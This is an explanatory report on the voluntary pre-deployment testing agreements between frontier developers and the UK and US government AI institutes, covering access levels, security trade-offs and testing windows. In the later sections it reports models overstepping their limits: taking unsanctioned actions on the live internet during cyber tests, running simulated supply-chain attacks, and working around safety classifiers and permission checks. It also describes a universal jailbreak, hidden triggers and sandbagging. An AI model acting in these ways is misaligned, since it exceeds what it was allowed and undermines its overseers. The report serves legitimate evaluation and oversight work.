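# What government AI institutes receive under voluntary pre-deployment agreements with developers

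## The two institutes and the agreements they have signed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. These models come from frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Under voluntary pre-deployment agreements, a developer lets one or both institutes examine a new model before releasing it.

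In a pre-deployment (pre-release) test, the institute's staff give the model tasks that test for abilities that could do harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a simulated company network or troubleshooting laboratory work with a dangerous virus. They record how far it gets. They may also try to get round its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help) to see how much effort that takes. Testing early leaves the developer time to strengthen a filter or hold the model back. Both are harder after release, and a developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall it.

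No law in either country requires developers to submit to any of this. A bank supervisor has a legal right, backed by penalties, to see a bank's records and question its staff, whereas AISI and CAISI get only what each company has agreed to give them. Finding out what that is takes some work, because most of the agreements are unpublished and the published ones mostly cover other things.

### AISI and CAISI

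AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the new name alongside a deal to use Anthropic's help in public services. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, describes the institute's goal as equipping governments, industry and wider society with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and of possible solutions. Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since the institute opened. AISI is not a regulator and cannot license models, delay releases or impose fines.

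CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and is not a regulator. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a 2023 executive order by President Biden set it up as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute survived, and the administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

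That name has since changed too. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The agreements and nearly all the commentary on them predate the change and use the name CAISI.

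An administration can rename and rearrange the centre this freely because Congress has never written it into law. The House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly held the job for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

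CAISI is also short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The story's main claim, that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, rests on two anonymous former officials. Reuters, relaying another outlet's account, reported that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

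Critics told the Associated Press that findings could now be altered or muted to suit the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The developers signed their agreements with a standards laboratory, but the people who now see their unreleased models answer in part to the president's staff.

### Who has signed

Five frontier developers have agreements with CAISI. Four of them also have one with AISI.

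| Developer | With CAISI | With AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum of 13 February 2025, text public |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum of 21 July 2025, text public |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Memorandum of 11 December 2025, text public |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026, announcement only |
| xAI | May 2026 | – |

ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that xAI has agreed to pre-deployment testing by both governments. NIST's official announcement names xAI as a partner of CAISI, but the one AISI made at that time covers only Microsoft.

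The institutes also have an agreement with each other. Before either changed its name, they agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, "share model access". Under those terms, a model that reaches one government could reach the other. Only the unpublished agreements could show whether the developer would have to consent first.

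In ITPro, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the usual reason for a company to sign. She said Microsoft does plenty of its own testing, but testing for national security risks takes expertise that only institutes like these two, and the agencies they work with, have. This is plausible, because a software company employs few people who know from classified work what a serious attack on a power grid requires.

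### What the British texts contain

The UK government has published three memoranda in full, but they contain little about how pre-deployment testing works. They are partnership documents about economic growth and better public services, and each has only a few lines about AISI.

The earliest agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by Peter Kyle, then science secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of it concerns how AI might help citizens find government information. In the one sentence about AISI, the two sides say they will continue their research collaboration to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and will work together to reduce those risks.

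Five months later Kyle signed a second memorandum, this one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2025). The commitments in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) are looser still. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and risks, but every concrete item (a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, work on safeguards) is listed under "may include". Neither memorandum contains a promise to give AISI access to a model before or after release.

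Google DeepMind went further. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company undertakes to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information on what those models can do, their economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. Of the three, this comes closest to a pre-deployment agreement, but it still falls some way short. The memorandum does not define "priority technical access", which could mean access before release or access ahead of other outsiders. It also gives British scientists "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, which is unrelated to safety testing.

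The legal terms are short enough to set out completely:

- **Legal force.** All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for a separate contract, such as a nondisclosure agreement, that does bind. No such contract is public.
- **Confidentiality.** Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has anything on this. The parties must handle shared data in line with privacy law, and must not process personal data between them without a further agreement. That protects people whose details turn up in a dataset. It does not touch a company's trade secrets or AISI's test results.
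- **Publication.** There is no clause on whether AISI may publish what it finds, or whether the company sees the findings first.
- **Withdrawal.** There is no clause on this either. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months and the other two have no end date. A party to a non-binding arrangement can simply stop, so an exit clause would add little except a notice period. AISI has no published promise of notice from anyone.

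All three also have wording that separates the partnership from government purchasing. The Google DeepMind version is the fullest, stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts. The drafters had reason to be careful, because the department that houses the testers is also exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer with the company.

AISI's testing began before these memoranda were signed, and on other terms, so the memoranda are not the testing agreements themselves. AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's models for two years when the company signed its memorandum. The OpenAI memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with AISI, and the Anthropic one to a collaboration that will "continue". The terms that set which model AISI gets, for how long and under what secrecy must be in an earlier document that neither side has released, if they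 were written down at all.

There may be a second Google DeepMind memorandum. On the day the government published its text, Isaac and Larter announced a new memorandum with AISI on "foundational security and safety research". They said it includes sharing the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, issuing joint reports, and research on topics such as how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The government's text partly overlaps with this description. It provides for joint research, access to models and an exchange of information on economic effects, and it has a general rule for handling any data the parties share. It does not mention joint reports or monitoring a model's reasoning. Isaac and Larter were either describing another document or overstating what the published one covers.

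No agreement text is available for Microsoft. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describe the partnership in nearly the same words. The two sides will work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and on how effective safeguards are. They will also study how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive situations. Both documents list these research subjects without specifying which models Microsoft will hand over or when.

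### What is known of the American agreements

NIST has announced its agreements in press releases without publishing the text of any of them. Under the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute was to receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release", in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress. That is more definite than anything in the British memoranda. CRS also points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

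NIST filled part of that gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also disclosed that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Nobody has disclosed when the renegotiation took place or what either side gained or gave up.

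According to the release, the agreements are meant to share information, prompt voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". That last aim is very different from the safety research of 2024. By the time of the release, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Microsoft says that under its own agreement, it and CAISI will build shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse.

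CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the government may also take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The taskforce is made up of national security specialists from several agencies, which NIST does not list.

Governments normally use "MOU" for non-binding agreements, which suggests that these are not binding, but NIST did not state their legal force. Any terms on confidentiality, publication and withdrawal are also unknown. ABC News reported that CAISI has stopped making its research public and that members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The cause could be a term in the renegotiated agreements or a decision inside the administration, but outsiders cannot tell which without the texts.

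### Executive Order 14409

The security agencies have run a second American channel since June 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the defence of government computer networks, but Section 3 deals with new AI models.

The scheme starts with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. Three bodies must build it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, but must first consult the National Cyber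 Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

Developers then take part through a voluntary framework. A company with a model in development can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The company and the government then choose those partners together, to let defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, use the model early.

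The order names only "the Federal Government" as the recipient of the model. It does not mention CAISI by name, and it mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as the channel through which the drafters consult the commerce secretary. Reuters reports that CAISI "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but does not specify the role. It is not public whether a model that CAISI is already testing under its own agreement would need to move into the new scheme, or how it would do so.

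The scheme is also narrower than CAISI's work because its threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The order offers more than the British memoranda, at least on confidentiality. It makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, all of which protect the developer from leaks. Section 3 does not provide for telling the public what the tests found. The government shares its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

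Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite the section as legal authority for making a company get permission. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress can still pass a licensing law and another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under existing statutes.

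In principle, then, a developer may decline every step. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also expects companies that join to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed or someone misreads a result, there is no independent expert to catch the error. The order's phrase "such a determination" could refer only to setting the threshold, but Liu reads it as also covering the classification of individual models, and no other official has that job.

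Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They already have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

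The order requires consultation with three other offices, any of which could object to a bad decision. This only partly answers Liu's complaint about the lack of anyone outside the administration, because all three offices belong to it. There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret from developers, since a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to a cleared laboratory with no model to sell. The proposal's weaker point is that these centres depend on defence contracts and the NSA is part of the defence department, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

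### The framework nobody has published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that they had met the deadline, but it did not release the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, as expected from the order, while the framework itself is unclassified. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

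OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the White House later showed the finished version to a selected group. Smaller companies and developers of open-source models were mostly excluded, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, which can plan around rules that their smaller rivals cannot read. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

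The nonprofit Protect Democracy had meanwhile sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but it soon broke down. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that around the start of November the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy, declining to produce key documents about the framework.

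## Which version of a model the testers get, and what they can do with it

The testing terms are unpublished, so the best evidence of what the institutes receive comes from their tests. A model's name doesn't fully identify what they receive, because a developer can provide the same model in several forms.

The public version of a model has every safeguard in place. For GPT-5.5, these include refusal training and monitoring. OpenAI also acts against individual accounts and reserves some kinds of help for users it trusts, according to its system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model). When OpenAI prepares a model for testers, it can remove all, some or none of these safeguards.

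*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into three classes. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's workings and train it further. White-box access opens all of its internal calculations to them.

### Five degrees of access

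At the lowest level of access, testers use the same product as everyone else. They learn what an ordinary customer can get out of it and, if they try to get around its safeguards, how hard that is. They learn much less about what the model is able to do, because if it refuses to attack a practice network, they can't tell whether it could have. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how many requests a customer may send can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

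A developer can instead supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. It may switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. It may also provide a "helpful-only" model, one never trained to refuse. Testers use such versions to find out how much harm the model could do if somebody defeated its safeguards or stole it, but they do not learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat. If the developer switches off only the classifiers, the model keeps its refusal training, so a poor result could still mean that it was declining to help.

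Testers who can only ask questions also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand tries, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let testers read all of it. When a model fails a task, the testers can then see whether it refused, misunderstood the task or tried hard and got stuck. They may also notice it planning something it shouldn't. But the written reasoning can leave out whatever really led to the answer, so an innocent-looking transcript is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

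In fine-tuning, the testers train the finished model a little more, on examples they choose, to find out what a determined attacker could turn it into. Charnock and colleagues consider this a more reliable guide to the upper limit of a model's abilities than questions alone. They think it is especially valuable when outsiders could do the same because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Fine-tuning does not show how the unaltered model would behave, and a weak result may only mean that the testers chose poor examples.

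Grey-box access can also include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without asking the same question a thousand times.

The deepest access lets testers inspect the model's weights and the calculations it performs with them. They can look for a hidden trigger that would make a well-behaved model misbehave, which they might never find by asking it questions. They can also look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But nobody can yet fully work out how a model will behave from its weights, so a model could have either problem even if testers find no sign of it.

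According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have proved the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). They relied on public information and accept that companies may have given more access than they have disclosed. If Charnock and colleagues are right, testers have examined the leading commercial systems in much less depth than the models anyone can download.

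One kind of access can't easily make up for the lack of another. For example, a tester with the complete training data but no view of the model's internals would still struggle to find a hidden trigger. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three levels of access, each covering model access, information and time. They think the middle level, which includes fine-tuning and word probabilities, is "clearly within reach" for developers today.

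### What the institutes have had

The only public information on this point for CAISI is one sentence in NIST's May 2026 announcement. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can evaluate abilities and risks that bear on national security. CAISI is therefore often better placed than a customer to evaluate these. NIST did not say that developers always do this, and it did not name those that do or specify which safeguards they remove.

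The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often takes highly sensitive information about the methods and people involved. Officials cannot type that information into an ordinary commercial service, so it makes sense that the agreements allow classified testing. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a developer would probably have to install a copy of its model in a government-approved facility. NIST has not described the arrangement. Hosting a copy would not in itself entitle CAISI to inspect or fine-tune it.

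In 2025 staff from both institutes looked for ways round the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies fixed the weaknesses the staff found. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the companies gave "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that are not public. Charnock and colleagues are more specific, listing several versions of constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on a written set of rules about what to block, and the scores those filters gave.

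The scores help testers by showing how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which a refusal alone does not reveal, so they can adjust the next one. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access, so the institutes have had more than question-and-answer access, at least to the filters. The 2025 work measured how well the protections held up, not what the underlying models could do.

When AISI tests hacking ability, it turns protections off. The public learned more about this practice through an accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI's staff ran models on two hacking challenges. In 122 attempts, they found 19 instances of a model taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more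 examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. In a statement quoted by the news site CyberScoop, AISI said it had permitted internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, "as was standard in our cyber testing". It accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

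AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same tendency before OpenAI released it, this time entirely in simulation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how staff used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the outside world. They told GPT-6 Astra to complete a hacking evaluation and watched whether it went beyond the permitted targets. They switched off the cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them.

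GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that it made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The simulations used invented situations and ran with the model's filters off, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the public product attacks anyone.

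### The Zero Energy tests

AISI's hardest published test of hacking ability uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without human help. AISI built the range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and designed it to resemble the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in.

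AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards disabled. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra was a pre-release one, which the staff tested from 10 to 13 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main results:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
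| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold inside. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so it can separate breaking in from moving around afterwards.

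Other limits mean that the results may understate what the model can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, which proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. Deeper access would help most with interpreting failures. Fine-tuning, for example, might show whether GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability or only needed better preparation.

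Even so, access without safeguards let AISI check OpenAI's own rating of the danger. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, its top tier, if the model meets either of two criteria. One is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating. The safeguards would have prevented an outsider using the public product from checking this.

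There is less evidence of deeper access, such as fine-tuning or inspecting weights. *Early lessons*, which covers AISI's first year, lists fine-tuning among the institute's methods but does not identify the models it fine-tuned. No public account shows either institute inspecting the weights of a closed frontier model.

### One model with its safeguards on and off

AISI measured both the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and the protections around it. This work shows why a single test result can mislead.

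To test GPT-5.5's ability, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The classifiers were presumably off, since AISI later described testing without them as its standard practice. AISI warned that such results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get.

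The staff also attacked the safeguards OpenAI had built for public use. In six hours they developed a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypasses the safeguards whatever the request. The AI news site The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

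On its own, the range result might suggest that one in five customers who wanted to break into a small company could do so. The public product would have refused many of them. The jailbreak on its own makes the safeguards look nearly worthless, but that would matter little if the model behind them were a poor hacker. An attacker using the public product needs both to get past the safeguards and to have the model finish the job:

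chance of a successful attack = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then succeeds

Based on the range result, the second number is about 20% for a small, weakly defended network, though with only ten attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The first number was close to 100% for anyone who had the jailbreak before OpenAI's updates, and is unknown for everyone else. The jailbreak took AISI's specialists six hours, but it might take an amateur months, or no time if somebody posted the method online. Multiplying the two numbers gives only an approximation, because a model may work less well under a jailbreak than with its safeguards switched off.

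Percentages from safeguards-on tests need similar care. A refusal rate is useful for comparing two models on the same test, but it doesn't measure the risk of an attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent try, someone who needed just one forbidden answer from Astra would have an 83% chance of getting it within twenty requests, while someone whose plan needed twenty forbidden answers in a row would almost certainly fail. Account monitoring might stop either of them long before the twentieth request.

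Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested. OpenAI also offers approved security users a more permissive version, with monitoring, through a programme called Daybreak. AISI's safeguards-off result is a closer guide to what those users have than to what the public has, and closer still to what someone who stole the weights would have.

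### The security objection to deeper access

Developers have a serious reason to limit what they hand over, because every outsider with access to a model is another possible route for theft. The fullest treatment of this problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The project drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and Google supported it. The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government bodies such as AISI and CAISI, though much of it applies to those bodies too.

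Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about it to build a similar one, or tamper with it. A method for defeating its safeguards could leak. Staff could expose confidential material by mistake. An intruder could steal a tester's login or use an account the developer forgot to close.

The paper then rates each kind of access for each risk. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals, which includes fine-tuning, is the most dangerous overall. Asking the model questions is among the safest, but a rival can still train a copycat model on the answers.

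These ratings are expert judgments, and the authors say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the incidents they cite did not involve safety testers. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. That case is a strong argument against sending testers a file they can copy, but a much weaker one against letting them examine a model that stays with the developer.

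Most of the proposed protections rely on that difference. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers while testers send instructions through a controlled connection, or having testers work at the company's offices. Hurel and colleagues add security screening, logs of everything a tester does, logins that expire automatically, and sealed computing environments that prevent copying. Contracts would require testers to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

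These measures would not remove the risk entirely. Researchers have reconstructed part of a commercial language model from its outputs alone, and access to its internal calculations would give a thief more information. Some of the technology is also immature. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, one type of sealed environment, still need every party to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before they can handle very large computations. Setting up these measures would also take time from a developer's security staff, who may have little to spare.

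The two papers seem to disagree most about fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues put it in their riskiest category, while Charnock and colleagues include it in a level of access that they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which copy of the model the testers are changing. The worst danger Hurel and colleagues describe is a lasting change that affects every later user. A tester cannot cause that by fine-tuning a separate copy in a sealed environment that the developer then deletes. The copy could still be dangerous if it escaped, but so could the models without safeguards that developers already supply.

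Government testers can hold security clearances and risk prosecution if they leak classified material, which makes it safer to give them access. But AISI tests models from several competing companies (it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by RUSI's count). A spy who got into its systems might reach more than one developer's secrets, and an honest employee could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Developers therefore have good reason to ask for strict controls, which are a better answer than refusing to allow fine-tuning or inspection at all.

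The models themselves caused the July incident at AISI by going beyond the limits of the test. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by models but concentrate on human attackers and human error, so most of their controls would protect a model from outsiders rather than outsiders from a model. AISI's later tests did more to contain the models. The September test took place entirely in simulation, and the staff kept the Zero Energy range off the internet. This isolation makes it safer to test a model without safeguards, but it also removes tools and information that a real attacker's model could find online.

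## How long the testers have before release

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range for four days in November 2026, long enough for a dozen attempts at one hacking test. A fuller assessment also covers biology, safeguards and the model's own conduct, and all of it has to fit into the testing window, the time between the testers' first access to a model and its release.

The testing window runs from when testers can first send the model requests until its release. Advance notice helps them prepare but doesn't count as part of the window. The useful part ends before release, because testers must check their results and report them while the developer can still act. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists testing dates that an AI model collected from developers' documents and miclchen then spot-checked. AISI began testing Claude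 Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days, and Anthropic released the model on 24 November. The window was therefore at least eleven days, and Anthropic had about three of them to respond after testing ended.

"Release" can also mean several things, since a developer may give a model to its own staff, then to selected partners, and only later to the public. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "over the coming days". Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two versions with the same weights. The public got Claude Fable 5.1, while vetted users could get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. A promise of "a week before release" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who receives the model at the end of that week.

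### Use inside the company

A developer's own staff often use a model before outsiders see it, and some of the danger starts then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a threat model that includes harmful hacking the model starts without authorisation, both during internal development and after launch. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet comply with the new safeguards.

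Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use during this stage found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

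A government test that starts a week before public release cannot prevent anything the model did to its developer's systems in the weeks before the test. The test is also unlikely to reveal behaviour that occurs in only one in 10,000 cases, because testers would need to run about 30,000 realistic tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

One remedy is to start the testing period earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests that a developer file a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would initially be ten days and might rise to ninety. Training could continue in the meantime, because pausing it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

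The proposal would mainly give the developer more time for its own tests. AISI and CAISI would benefit only if they also received the checkpoint, and none of the published British memoranda includes a commitment to provide access that early.

### The windows on record

Across outside evaluators of all kinds, Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranges from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The most specific figures in miclchen's list for recent models are these:

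| Model | Tester | Time on record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before launch; three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of simulated attacks |
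| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days of testing |

METR and SecureBio are private evaluators, so all the government figures in the table come from one developer, Anthropic. The only Google model in the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which unnamed outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. The list has no entry for Gemini 4. miclchen warns that many developers disclose outside testing without saying how long it lasted, and that the models in the list may not be typical.

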